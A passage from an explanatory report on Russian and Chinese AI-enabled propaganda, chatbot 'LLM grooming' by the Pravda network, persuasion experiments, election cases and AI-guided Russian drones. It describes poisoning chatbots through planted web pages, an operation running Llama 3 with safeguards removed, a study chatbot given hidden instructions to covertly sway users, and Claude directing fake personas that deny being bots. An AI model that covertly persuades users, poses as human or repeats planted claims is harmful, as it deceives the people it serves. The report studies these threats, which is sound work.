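AI-generated propaganda still needs accounts that can get it in front of readers. OpenAI found that a user linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network with about 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel, had generated seven tweets with a single prompt. Six of them appeared on different X accounts. The most popular got more than 150,000 views, from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular got 57, from an account with 827. The tweets were not identical, so their wording may explain some of the gap.

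OpenAI rates influence operations from 1 (no spread beyond one platform) to 6 on the Breakout Scale, which the Brookings Institution published. The four operations below all used ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the third.

| Operation and likely origin | What ChatGPT wrote | Audience | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tech and Tariffs", China | Short comments and cartoons | Almost none | 1 |
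| Rybar, Russia | Batches of posts in several languages | Up to 150,000 views for one tweet | High 3 |
| International Burke Institute, Russia | Posts promoting a fake think tank | Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers | Low 3 |
| "Manuel Godsin", Russia | Long articles on African politics | Readers of real African news sites | Low 4 |

The highest-rated operation had weak social media pages, one with about 3,000 followers and others with almost none. It scored well because real newspapers published its articles.

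Local employees, schools and news editors gave a Russian operation in Latin America credibility that it could not have generated with AI alone. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, calls the operation Dark Clark and reports that it ran a fake research platform. The local people it hired apparently did honest research without knowing that Russians were in charge, according to Antoniuk (2026) in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, reports that the operators also tricked schools into holding events that the operation could use against Ukraine, and placed invented stories in real news outlets. The operators used ChatGPT to translate, edit and help forge leaked documents.

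### Storm-1516

Storm-1516 is Microsoft's name for a Russian operation that has spread invented stories since 2023. Microsoft considers it a likely offshoot of the Internet Research Agency, the company behind the fake American activists of 2016, according to DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026). Western officials believe the GRU backs it. Ukrainian intelligence says a GRU unit paid for its servers and AI tools, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg investigation. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign interference online, corroborated links to a GRU officer but could not confirm that he was directly involved.

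One of the people involved is John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who fled to Russia in 2016, according to *Russian Influence Campaign Shifts to Target Ukraine’s European Allies Funding its Defense* (Huet, Wolf and Maitland, 2026), an analysis for NewsGuard, which tracks misinformation. The GRU allegedly paid him to set up an AI server in Russia, according to *Russia’s biggest disinformation machine isn’t RT—it’s run by a Florida ex-cop* (Euromaidan Press, 2025). Dougan denies any link to the Russian government and told NewsGuard he had never heard of Storm-1516.

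A story from November 2025 is typical of the operation. A website posing as Britain's *Daily Express* reported that the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, had badly injured an airport worker while piloting his plane and had promised compensation to keep the accident secret. The article used the name of a real journalist, who works for a different newspaper, and included a video of a man who said he was the victim. The airport said there had been no such accident and no such employee. Accounts on X and Telegram spread the story, which got 7.8 million views in four days. Two days after the story appeared, the German parliament passed a budget with more aid for Ukraine.

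According to Huet and colleagues, Storm-1516 spread 34 false claims about France and Germany between January 2025 and February 2026. The claims drew 274 million views on X, or about 8 million per claim. They reached far fewer people than that, since X counts a view each time a post appears on someone's screen. Posting more did not reliably bring in more readers. The Merz story drew 7.8 million views from 1,410 posts, or about 5,500 per post. A forged claim linking President Macron to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein drew 20.4 million views from 38,000 posts, or about 540 per post.

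Dougan's network runs its own copies of Meta's open-weight model Llama 3, with the safeguards removed, to write for more than 300 fake news sites, according to the OECD's *AI-Powered Russian Disinformation Network Expands with Hundreds of Fake News Sites* (2025). It also uses AI to process the audio and video in its stories.

Until mid-2025, the operators published mostly on invented local news sites that they filled with AI-generated articles. Since July 2025, they have repeatedly copied the names and logos of real outlets instead, presumably because they found that publishing more articles did not make an unknown newspaper believable.

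They also depend on people with large followings, who can spread a story more effectively than fake accounts can. Meduza reported that one anonymous X account with more than 630,000 followers has posted almost 60 of the group's stories. In November 2023 the group claimed that associates of Ukraine's president had bought two yachts with stolen aid. JD Vance, then a senator and now vice president, repeated the claim when explaining why he opposed more aid. The operation was only a few months old at the time. It now produces much more, and in early 2026 it was publishing stories at twice the rate of a year earlier.

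### Spamouflage and the Chinese police

China's best-known operation, Spamouflage, posts a huge amount of material that hardly anyone reads. In 2023, Meta linked it to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user who wanted to discredit Takaichi seems to have been part of the same operation, because their requests led OpenAI to a website the company had already linked to Spamouflage.

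The user called the work "cyber special operations" and described a large bureaucracy, with 300 operators in one province alone who experimented with Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, on their own computers. OpenAI could not confirm these details, though it found online activity that matched several of the user's claims. The user's unit reported making more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of the posts, or less than 0.3%, got more than 300 shares or comments. The campaign against Takaichi did even worse, and none of the videos OpenAI found on one of the campaign's YouTube channels had more than four views.

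Much of this work is meant to frighten or silence critics of the Chinese government, including those who live abroad, and some of it can succeed even if only the target sees it. The user claimed that operators had posed as American immigration officials to warn one dissident, and had published a fake obituary and pictures of a gravestone for another who was still alive. They also claimed to have filed thousands of false complaints against a third dissident's X account. X had restricted that account by November 2025, although OpenAI could not establish why. View counts do not measure the harm done when an exile in California stops posting out of fear and loses a freedom that democracies promise.

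Chinese operators have also taken part in American public debates. One group that OpenAI described in June 2026 probably worked for a private technology company with provincial governments as clients. It posted comments and images on X blaming data centres for higher electricity bills, often next to links to genuine news stories. OpenAI depends on data centres, so it has an interest in this subject, but it acknowledged that the public's concerns were real and found no sign that the campaign had spread beyond the group's own accounts.

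### The GoLaxy documents

Another Chinese company, GoLaxy, offers a more precise service. A research institute affiliated with the Chinese Academy of Sciences founded the company in 2010, according to Defense One (2025). In public, GoLaxy analyses opinion for Chinese companies and the government. In August 2025, Vanderbilt University researchers Goldstein and Benson revealed a cache of its internal papers. In them, GoLaxy claims it can also change opinion for the government, using what it calls the Smart Propaganda System, or GoPro, according to a New York Times report copied in the AI Incident Database.

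Goldstein and Benson told Lawfare that GoPro collects millions of pieces of data a day, builds psychological profiles and generates personas. It is designed to tailor messages to the reader, which Spamouflage hardly attempts. The 399 pages of documents describe work in Hong Kong and Taiwan, and possibly in the United States, according to The Record. They also include photographs of Americans.

The documents are better evidence of what GoLaxy wanted to sell than of what it achieved. The company wrote that its system had "already produced certain political effects", in a translation quoted by Thomson, but a contractor has an incentive to tell customers this. A person's photograph in a presentation may mean that the company had a full profile of them, or only that it wanted to impress a buyer. There is no public confirmation that the Chinese government directly controls GoLaxy, though the company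 appears to follow Beijing's security priorities.

### Writing for chatbots

Propaganda sites that few people visit may still reach the public through chatbots. A false claim can enter a chatbot's answers in two ways. Developers train models on text from the web, so a model may absorb a claim that appears on enough pages and repeat it until a later version replaces that model. Many chatbots also search the web when someone asks a question and summarise what they find, so a claim can appear in answers within hours of being published. A few pages may be enough if nobody else has written about the subject. Researchers call such a gap in reliable information a "data void", and they call deliberate attempts to plant claims "LLM grooming", after large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

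The main suspect is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 Russia-linked websites aimed at 49 countries. It published 3.6 million articles in 2024, nearly 10,000 a day, according to American Sunlight Project figures in NewsGuard's audit, which the AI Incident Database reproduces. The network republishes Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers instead of writing its own stories, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The Decoder reported that one of its sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day.

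In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (*Science*, 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues argue that the duplicated articles, clumsy pages and tiny audience point to a network built for machines. These features are reasonable evidence of what the operators intend, but they don't show that the method works. The evidence of intent isn't conclusive either, because a team paid by the article might produce much the same thing.

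### Why the tests disagree

In March 2025 McKenzie Sadeghi and Isis Blachez of NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the Pravda network's false claims in about one of every three answers. Seven months later *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study by Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review, found a rate of 5%. The researchers asked four chatbots 13 questions, each four times in each of two countries, and 21 of the 416 answers supported a false claim. Links to a Pravda site appeared in 34 answers (8%), but four of those used the link to support the falsehood.

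The wording of the questions probably explains much of the difference. One of NewsGuard's questions was "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", according to The Daily Declaration (2025). This falsely implies that Ukraine's president banned Donald Trump's social network, and a chatbot designed to be helpful may supply a reason. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it, and that version produced no links to Pravda sites, according to their appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*.

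The two teams also chose different questions and chatbots. NewsGuard's questions were all based on 15 false stories from the network, while three of the 13 questions in the Harvard study concerned broad claims that well-known media had already debunked. NewsGuard tested six chatbots that the Harvard study did not. Alyukov and colleagues also accuse NewsGuard of counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation, and of not publishing enough detail for others to check. They ran their own test on 22 April 2025, several weeks after NewsGuard's audit. By then, a chatbot that searched for one of the false stories NewsGuard had tested could have found NewsGuard's correction.

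The 5% figure also averages chatbots that performed very differently. Google's Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 false answers, while the other three together were wrong about 2% of the time. The test used only 13 questions, so replacing a few of them could have changed the result considerably.

Alyukov and colleagues concluded that data voids, rather than grooming, explain most of the failures, because nearly all the Pravda links appeared in answers to narrow questions that reliable outlets had not covered. But the two explanations overlap. Every story a propagandist invents starts out in a data void because nobody else has written about it yet, and a competent groomer would target those narrow questions. The study does show that people are unlikely to run into these claims unless they ask about something obscure.

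The result of the newest large test falls in between. CASM Technology, a research laboratory, found that chatbots cited a Russian propaganda group's falsehoods as legitimate in nearly 500 of 3,000 queries (Drozdiak, 2026, *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*). The British think tank Demos published the work in July 2026.

| Test | What counted as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|
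| NewsGuard, March 2025 | Repeating a false claim | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | Supporting a false claim | 5% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | Supporting it with a Pravda link | 1% |
| CASM Technology, July 2026 | Citing a falsehood as legitimate | About 17% |

The tests asked different things, so the rise from 5% to 17% does not mean that chatbots got worse. None of these rates applies to ordinary use either. If, hypothetically, one question in 10,000 touched on a planted story, then at a failure rate of 17%, about one answer in 59,000 would contain the falsehood.

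The gaps may be growing, however. Many news companies block AI companies from collecting their articles, often over copyright, while propaganda sites welcome the collection. Planted material also reaches sources that people trust more and chatbots rely on more. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* describes links to the network in Wikipedia articles and in the notes that X users add to correct misleading posts. Readers may then see the network's claims credited to a more respectable source.

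### Swarms of AI personas

Propagandists who lack an audience can reach people through chatbots, or they can create fake personas convincing enough to build a following. Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals in different words, adapt to reactions as they happen, need little human supervision and can work across platforms.

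Older networks of fake accounts posted the same text on a schedule, and platforms caught them by looking for accounts that behaved too much alike. In an AI swarm, each persona could have its own slang, interests and sleeping hours. It might spend months discussing football or childcare in a local group before mentioning politics. If fifty of these personas agreed about a candidate, they would look like fifty people with independent opinions, and people are often influenced by what others around them seem to think.

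Schroeder and colleagues also expect that swarms with enough data may run millions of small tests and spread whichever message does best. The need for data is a serious limit. If 1% of viewers react to one version of a post and 1.2% to another, an operator would need roughly 43,000 views of each version to tell them apart reliably by the usual statistical standards. All 274 million views that Storm-1516 got for its French and German stories would be enough for about 3,200 such comparisons. Bigger differences take fewer views to detect, but an operator can learn almost nothing from an account with 57 views, however good the software is.

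Parts of a swarm already exist. In 2025 Anthropic found a commercial operation that used Claude to decide when fake accounts should comment, like or share, according to Candid.Technology. The system tracked each persona's traits and history, and replied with jokes when accused of being a bot. At least four campaigns used it. They resembled state operations, but Anthropic did not link them to any state. The Chinese team with the Facebook plan wanted believable personas with daily lives and backup accounts, who would interact with one another. Human staff still ran that operation, but they asked ChatGPT for code to automate some of it. GoLaxy advertises much of what else a swarm would need.

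None of these cases clearly has all five features. But Bret Schafer of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, told Drozdiak that he worries most about how easily AI agents can now run a campaign from research to distribution. A state could do this with a downloaded model, which OpenAI and Anthropic could not monitor. The campaign's personas would also be built to pass as ordinary users, so the lack of a confirmed swarm is much weaker evidence of absence than the lack of a confirmed blackout.

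## Does AI propaganda change beliefs, votes or trust?

A convincing fake persona harms a democracy only if somebody believes it. Experiments leave little doubt that AI can persuade people who are willing to listen, but foreign operations seldom reach such people, and nobody has shown that AI propaganda decided an election. Its effect on trust is harder to measure and may matter more.

### AI against expert persuaders

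*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the toughest test of AI persuasion so far. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with an AI model or a human, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

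The human persuaders were debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Shift toward the persuader's side, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
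| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI models | About 13 points |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but improved their results only slightly. The AI lost its advantage when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a debater. Those limits cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds. False claims worked about as well as true ones, and people could hardly tell which partners were making things up, which helps propagandists because they can invent as many claims as they need.

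In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to a children's charity. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for talking to a professional fundraiser.

Most of the persuasion wore off. When the team contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A state that won voters over in January would have to repeat most of the persuasion before a November election.

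Opinions about well-known candidates also seem harder to move than opinions about policies. According to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*, a chatbot in a 2025 study of American voters shifted support by nearly four points on a 100-point scale in about six minutes. That is still more than most advertising achieves. In experiments with 19,145 people, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) likewise found that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements (*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*).

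It is less clear that the conversation itself matters. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that tailoring a message to its reader, or letting the reader discuss it with the AI, added little to a single generic message. Hackenburg's results suggest this is because people respond more to the amount of information than to the exchange. In either format, the message can only persuade people who read it.

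### Eight weeks with a slanted chatbot

People in these experiments were paid to read the arguments. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) studied people who used a chatbot for their own purposes. The researchers built a chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for a month before the experiment began.

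For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Everyone else kept an ordinary chatbot. At the end, some of them also had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds about the policy.

The open conversation moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved it by 1 point (uncertainty range about −2 to 4). On a finer scale that combined three questions, the covert effect was barely detectable and about a tenth the size of the open one.

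The covert chatbot had few opportunities to persuade users. Four in ten never saw it mention basic income, even though the researchers had picked a subject that fits into everyday talk about jobs and money, and had added economic news to the service to encourage such talk. When the subject did come up, the chatbot typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

Users who did get the message still moved only about a fifth as far as those who had the open conversation. Timing probably explains part of that gap, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while a covert remark might have been weeks old. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey, the covert message had about two-fifths of the open conversation's effect. That comparison is weaker because people were not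 randomly assigned to this group.

The experiment imitates a company that secretly changes its own chatbot. Russia cannot do this to ChatGPT, though Beijing could press a Chinese company to do it to a model with users abroad. The company would risk losing some of those users, since participants given the slanted chatbot rated it as more biased and were less willing to keep using it. Russia plants false stories for chatbots to find, which gives it less control over what they tell people than hidden instructions would. Velez and colleagues think that biased sources could nevertheless have a larger effect than their hidden instructions did, but they did not test this.

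Politics is also a small part of what people discuss with chatbots. The paper cites figures from Anthropic for the last week of September 2026, about five weeks before the American midterm elections. About one in 200 American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and one in 10,000 included a request for advice on how to vote.

### A Russian site before and after AI

DC Weekly was a fake American news site that helped spread the false story about Ukrainian officials' yachts. Until 20 September 2023, its operators copied articles from other outlets almost word for word. Then they began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite the articles with a slant. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) uses this switch to make a rare comparison of the same operation with and without AI.

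The site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period before the switch, on a wider range of subjects. The researchers then showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine from before and after the switch. Both sets persuaded readers by about the same amount, and readers found the site equally credible.

This matches an earlier experiment with 8,221 Americans, which Stanford HAI summarised. Researchers had GPT-3 write its own versions of six real propaganda articles from Russian or Iranian campaigns. About 24% of people who read nothing agreed with an article's main claim, compared with 47% of those who read the original and 44% of those who read an AI version.

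So even an old model could write propaganda about as well as the propagandists, and much faster. Neither study shows how many people would have chosen to read these articles. If DC Weekly's audience stayed the same size, more than doubling its output would have changed very little.

### Who saw Russian posts in 2016

The best evidence on who sees foreign propaganda predates generative AI. For *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (2023), Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users several times during the 2016 presidential campaign and collected the posts that would have appeared in their feeds.

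The team roughly estimated that 32 million Americans could have seen at least one post from the Russian accounts, but 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure. Strong Republicans, few of whom needed persuading to vote for Donald Trump, had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents. In the last month of the campaign, the average user's daily feed contained about four posts from the Russian accounts, 35 from American politicians and 106 from national news media.

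People with more Russian posts in their feeds did not change their opinions or votes in any way the researchers could distinguish from chance. The largest shift toward Trump consistent with their estimate is about 0.8% of Twitter users. Only about a fifth of American adults used Twitter, so if 0.8% of users had switched from Clinton to Trump and nobody else had changed, the margin would have moved by about a third of a point, assuming that Twitter users voted at the same rate as everyone else. That is more than Trump's margin of about 0.2 points in Michigan, but to win, Clinton also needed Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, where his margins were larger than a third of a point, though still below 0.8 points.

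The study was observational, so people who follow accounts that share propaganda may differ from others in ways the survey missed. It also covers only Twitter posts. It leaves out the emails that Russian officers stole from the Democrats, which led the news for weeks and could have had a much larger effect.

### From readers to votes

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. Multiplying the two gives a rough estimate of the effect on an election.

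Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 million people vote. A foreign campaign reaches 2% of them, or 200,000 people, and 1% of those switch from one candidate to the other. Each of these 2,000 switched votes lowers one candidate's total by one and raises the other's by one, so the margin changes by 4,000 votes, or 0.04 percentage points.

| Voters the campaign reaches | Share of them who switch | Votes switched | Change in the margin |
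|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 2,000 | 4,000 votes (0.04 points) |
| 20% | 1% | 20,000 | 40,000 votes (0.4 points) |
| 2% | 10% | 20,000 | 40,000 votes (0.4 points) |
| 50% | 2% | 100,000 | 200,000 votes (2 points) |

A change of 0.04 points matters only in a near tie, such as Florida in 2000, where 537 votes out of almost 6 million decided the American presidency. A change of 0.4 points would not have reversed Moldova's 2024 referendum on joining the European Union, which passed by about 10,500 votes out of 1.5 million, or 0.7 points. A change of 2 points would reverse many national elections, but a foreign state would have to reach half the voters to achieve it.

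The switching rate here is a net figure, so each person the campaign drives to the other side cancels out one it wins over. If most of the audience already agrees with the message, as in 2016, the rate is close to zero. Persuading an opponent's supporter to stay at home changes the margin by only one vote. Producing more material with AI raises the totals only if new people see it.

### Romania's annulled election

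On 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a nationalist critic of NATO whom pollsters had given little chance, won the first round of Romania's presidential election with about 23% of the vote. He had declared no campaign spending. Two days before the runoff, the Constitutional Court annulled the election, citing undeclared funding and the opaque use of digital technology and AI in the campaign.

Romania's president had just published intelligence files on the case. They described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active in the two weeks before the vote, and a businessman who had paid about $381,000 to people promoting Georgescu there. They also recorded more than 85,000 attempted cyberattacks on election systems. But the court had already ordered a recount and confirmed the result, so there was no sign that anyone had tampered with the count.

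The files compared the campaign with Russian methods but offered no direct proof that Moscow ran it. The Romanian news outlet Snoop then reported that tax officials had traced the money for one of the TikTok campaigns to the National Liberal Party, a mainstream rival whose advertising seems to have ended up helping Georgescu. In September 2025 Romania's prosecutor general did blame Russia for a broad online campaign. He also charged Georgescu over an alleged plot to cause unrest after the annulment. Georgescu denies the allegation.

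The Romanian case is weak evidence for the power of AI propaganda. The court mentioned AI, but the published files mostly describe paid influencers and coordinated accounts, which a campaign can run without AI.

It is also uncertain how many votes the campaign won. Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of the third-placed candidate, who missed the runoff. If a covert campaign reached half the voters, it would have had to win over nearly 8% of them to account for that lead. This is far more than political advertising usually achieves with familiar candidates. But most Romanians had barely heard of Georgescu, and voters unhappy with every candidate they know may only need to hear that someone else is running. TikTok may be much better at introducing a candidate than at changing minds about one, and the persuasion experiments did not test this.

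The court-ordered rerun was serious on the scale of harm but not severe, because Romania had a working government throughout and elected Nicușor Dan, the centrist mayor of Bucharest, in May 2025. The court refused his opponent's request to annul that election too.

### Moldova in 2025

A similar campaign preceded Moldova's parliamentary election of September 2025, but the result was different. A BBC reporter joined a secret network whose organisers offered about $170 a month for posts attacking the pro-European government and told recruits to write them with ChatGPT. The BBC linked the network to 90 TikTok accounts, whose videos had drawn 23 million views since January; Moldova has about 2.4 million people.

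Moldova's governing party won just over 50% of the vote, about 2.6 points less than in 2021, and kept its majority. Russian propaganda might explain some of the loss, but so might high energy prices or weariness with the party in power. The authorities had also barred two pro-Russian parties shortly before the vote, so the result can't show how much effect the propaganda had. At most, it shows that a large paid network with AI writing tools was not enough to defeat a government with a comfortable lead.

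### The American midterms of 2026

Two weeks before the American midterms, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, senior Democrats on the congressional intelligence committees, described a new classified assessment to reporters (Matishak, 2026, *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms*). It found influence campaigns by Russia and China, and Himes said Iran and North Korea were active too. No country was trying to hack election systems or alter votes. Himes and Warner belong to the party they said Russia was attacking, and the assessment is secret, but their account matches what the intelligence agencies concluded about earlier elections.

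The best-documented case is a pair of fake videos targeting James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas. Storm-1516, the Russian operation behind the Merz story, posted them on 20 October from a new account with few followers. Fifteen apparent bots shared them, and about 12 hours later three large accounts reposted one of them. That video had about 857,000 views within a day, according to NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026). The total later passed 1.3 million, according to Shalev's newsletter article *Putin's Fakes Hit Talarico* (2026).

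A very generous estimate would assume that each of those views came from a different Texan voter and that 1% of those voters switched from Talarico to his opponent. Those 13,000 switched votes would change the margin by 26,000, or about a third of a point in a midterm, when about eight million Texans vote. In reality, many of the views came from people outside Texas or from the same people more than once. Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who attributed the videos to Storm-1516, told NPR that it is "hard to persuade anybody of anything, ever", but that propaganda can reinforce what people already believe. Lisa Kaplan, who runs the research company Alethea, thought the late posts were meant to make people angry or afraid and so affect whether they voted at all.

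Talarico was one of the candidates whom deepfakes (realistic AI forgeries) targeted most, according to *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026), an article mainly about American campaigns' own advertisements. He won, but he might have won by more without the deepfakes.

There may be no official account of the 2026 campaigns for some time. American intelligence agencies finished their assessment of the 2024 election in 2025, but its main findings became public only when *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found* (Matishak, 2026) reported them, citing people who knew of the assessment. Even a full report might not cover whether the propaganda worked. In their public assessment of the 2016 election, the agencies said they had not tried to judge the effect of propaganda on the outcome.

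### Effects that researchers have not tested

The main expected advantage of an AI swarm is that its personas could befriend people for months before mentioning politics, but no experiment has yet tested this. Hackenburg and colleagues studied conversations between strangers and note that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective. A swarm could also repeat its message often enough to offset the fading of persuasive effects that they measured. Researchers cannot ethically test these possibilities by releasing foreign propaganda into a real election.

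Surveys of voters would also miss the most efficient kind of influence, which is on lawmakers themselves. If a forged document changes the mind of one senator whose vote decides an aid package, it changes policy without changing public opinion. Nobody knows how many votes in Congress the yacht story affected, if any. Many Republicans already opposed more aid to Ukraine and might have used the story only to justify a decision they had made.

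### Damage to trust

Propaganda could also do harm by making people doubt everything, even if it persuades no one of a particular story. In 2020 the political communication researchers Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed about 2,000 British people versions of a deepfake of Barack Obama. The video left people uncertain more often than it deceived them, and those who felt uncertain trusted news on social media less.

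Politicians can benefit from such doubts by calling real evidence fake, an advantage that specialists call the "liar's dividend". In August 2024 Trump claimed that a photograph of a large crowd waiting for Kamala Harris at a Detroit airport was AI-generated, although many journalists and spectators had filmed the same crowd. The political scientists Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the tactic on more than 15,000 Americans. Politicians who falsely dismissed a real scandal as misinformation won back some support when the evidence was a written report, but not when it was a video. The experiments predate convincing AI video, so a denial might work better now.

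Warnings about propaganda can have a similar effect. In experiments in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, Emma Hoes and colleagues found in 2024 that fact-checks and lessons in spotting misinformation made people more sceptical of true statements as well as false ones. A government that repeatedly warns citizens that foreign forgeries are everywhere may therefore help propagandists by making people doubt true information.

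Eady and colleagues suggest that the Russian campaign of 2016 may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had succeeded. Partly for this reason, many Democrats doubted that Trump's victory was legitimate, and such doubts may have made it easier for others to believe in fraud four years later. In July 2026 Trump told Americans that foreign states threatened their elections. He said China had "bought, stolen, or hacked" voter data in 18 states, and implied that foreigners had manipulated votes. Intelligence reports he released the same day did not support his strongest claims, according to an Atlantic article quoted in Political Wire's *The Reality of Election Interference* (2026). Matishak reported that before the midterms, Himes and Warner rehearsed how they would respond if Trump used doubtful intelligence about foreign interference to stop the new Congress from taking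 its seats.

Romania shows how hard it is to respond without adding to the distrust. The court annulled the election because it thought a secret campaign had deprived voters of a free choice, but this also meant that the ballots of more than two million Georgescu voters would not count. Vice President JD Vance criticised the annulment in Munich in February 2025 as a sign of a weak democracy. In the first round of the rerun, the leading nationalist won 41%, far more than Georgescu had. Some of that support may have been a protest against the annulment, though the right-wing vote was also split among fewer candidates.

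But lost trust can return quickly. After the 2020 election, only 59% of American voters told the Pew Research Center that elections across the country had been run well, and 88% said so in 2024. Among Trump's voters, the share rose from 21% to 93%. Russia had much better AI tools in 2024 than in 2020 and used them, yet confidence rose, mainly because voters who had felt cheated in 2020 saw their candidate win. Foreign propaganda can give the losing side more reasons for suspicion, but probably only a losing candidate with a large following can turn that suspicion into a refusal to accept the result.

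## Could AI give these states a military or biological advantage?

A country can usually recover from a hacked power grid or a propaganda campaign because it still has its government, army and territory. It may not recover from losing a war, and a nuclear exchange or an engineered epidemic could kill far more people than any blackout. Russia already uses AI in combat and China is preparing to, but neither has gained a decisive advantage from it. There is less evidence about AI's role in nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, where the danger is mostly in the future.

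### What AI does in Russian drones

Drones carry out up to 80% of the Russian army's strikes in Ukraine, according to a Russian colonel cited in *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, a study by the American think tank CSIS. Russian software called Glaz/Groza turns drone footage into coordinates for artillery and has cut the time between spotting a target and hitting it from hours to minutes. Much of that gain probably comes from connecting drone crews directly to gunners, which ordinary software can do. In Russian military doctrine, AI advises commanders and does not replace them.

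AI matters more on board the drone. An operator usually steers by watching video from the drone's camera, so the drone is likely to miss if jamming cuts the radio link. With AI guidance, the operator picks a target on the screen and the drone steers itself, typically for the last 100 to 1,000 metres (Breaking Defense, 2025).

Russia's Molniya drone shows how cheap AI-guided drones have become. Volunteers first built it in garages from foam and plywood, and the state then paid for mass production. In *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, Bondar (2026) reports that the basic version cost about $300 at first and that all the mass-produced versions have simple AI guidance. The guidance follows a moving object that stands out from its background, without recognising what the object is. Russia's older Lancet drone costs about $50,000, roughly the price of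 160 basic Molniyas. In September 2025 Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s and 400 Lancets.

### Drones that choose their own targets

Another Russian drone, the V2U, seems able to search for a target and attack it without an operator. The V2Us that Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 had modems for communicating with an operator, but those recovered in October and November had none. Without a radio link, the drone has no control signal for defenders to jam, and nobody can call off its attack.

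Bondar describes seven V2U drones that left their planned route in May 2025 after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. She treats this as evidence that the drones chose their targets as a group. But V2Us recovered a month or two later still had modems, so an operator could have been involved in the May attack.

The evidence is better for an attack on a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed a student and two other men. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, the group of about six drones had cameras but no antennas, and none was transmitting. Each contained a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars. Ukrainian experts said the code on it showed which kinds of objects the drone could recognise and attack. They think an operator sent the drones to the petrol station,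 where the software chose a target, such as a propane tank.

This account comes from Ukrainian officials, who are party to the war. Reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones, but the published article does not show the drone that killed the three people. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe these were the first people Russia had killed without a human making the final decision. But Bondar had already linked civilian casualties to the V2U in April, so there may have been earlier cases.

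### Has AI changed the war?

Suppose, with invented numbers, that jamming lets only one drone in five hit its target and that AI guidance raises this to three in five. The army would then need fewer than two drones per hit instead of five, which has the same effect as tripling its drone production. A real gain of that size would matter greatly in a war of attrition.

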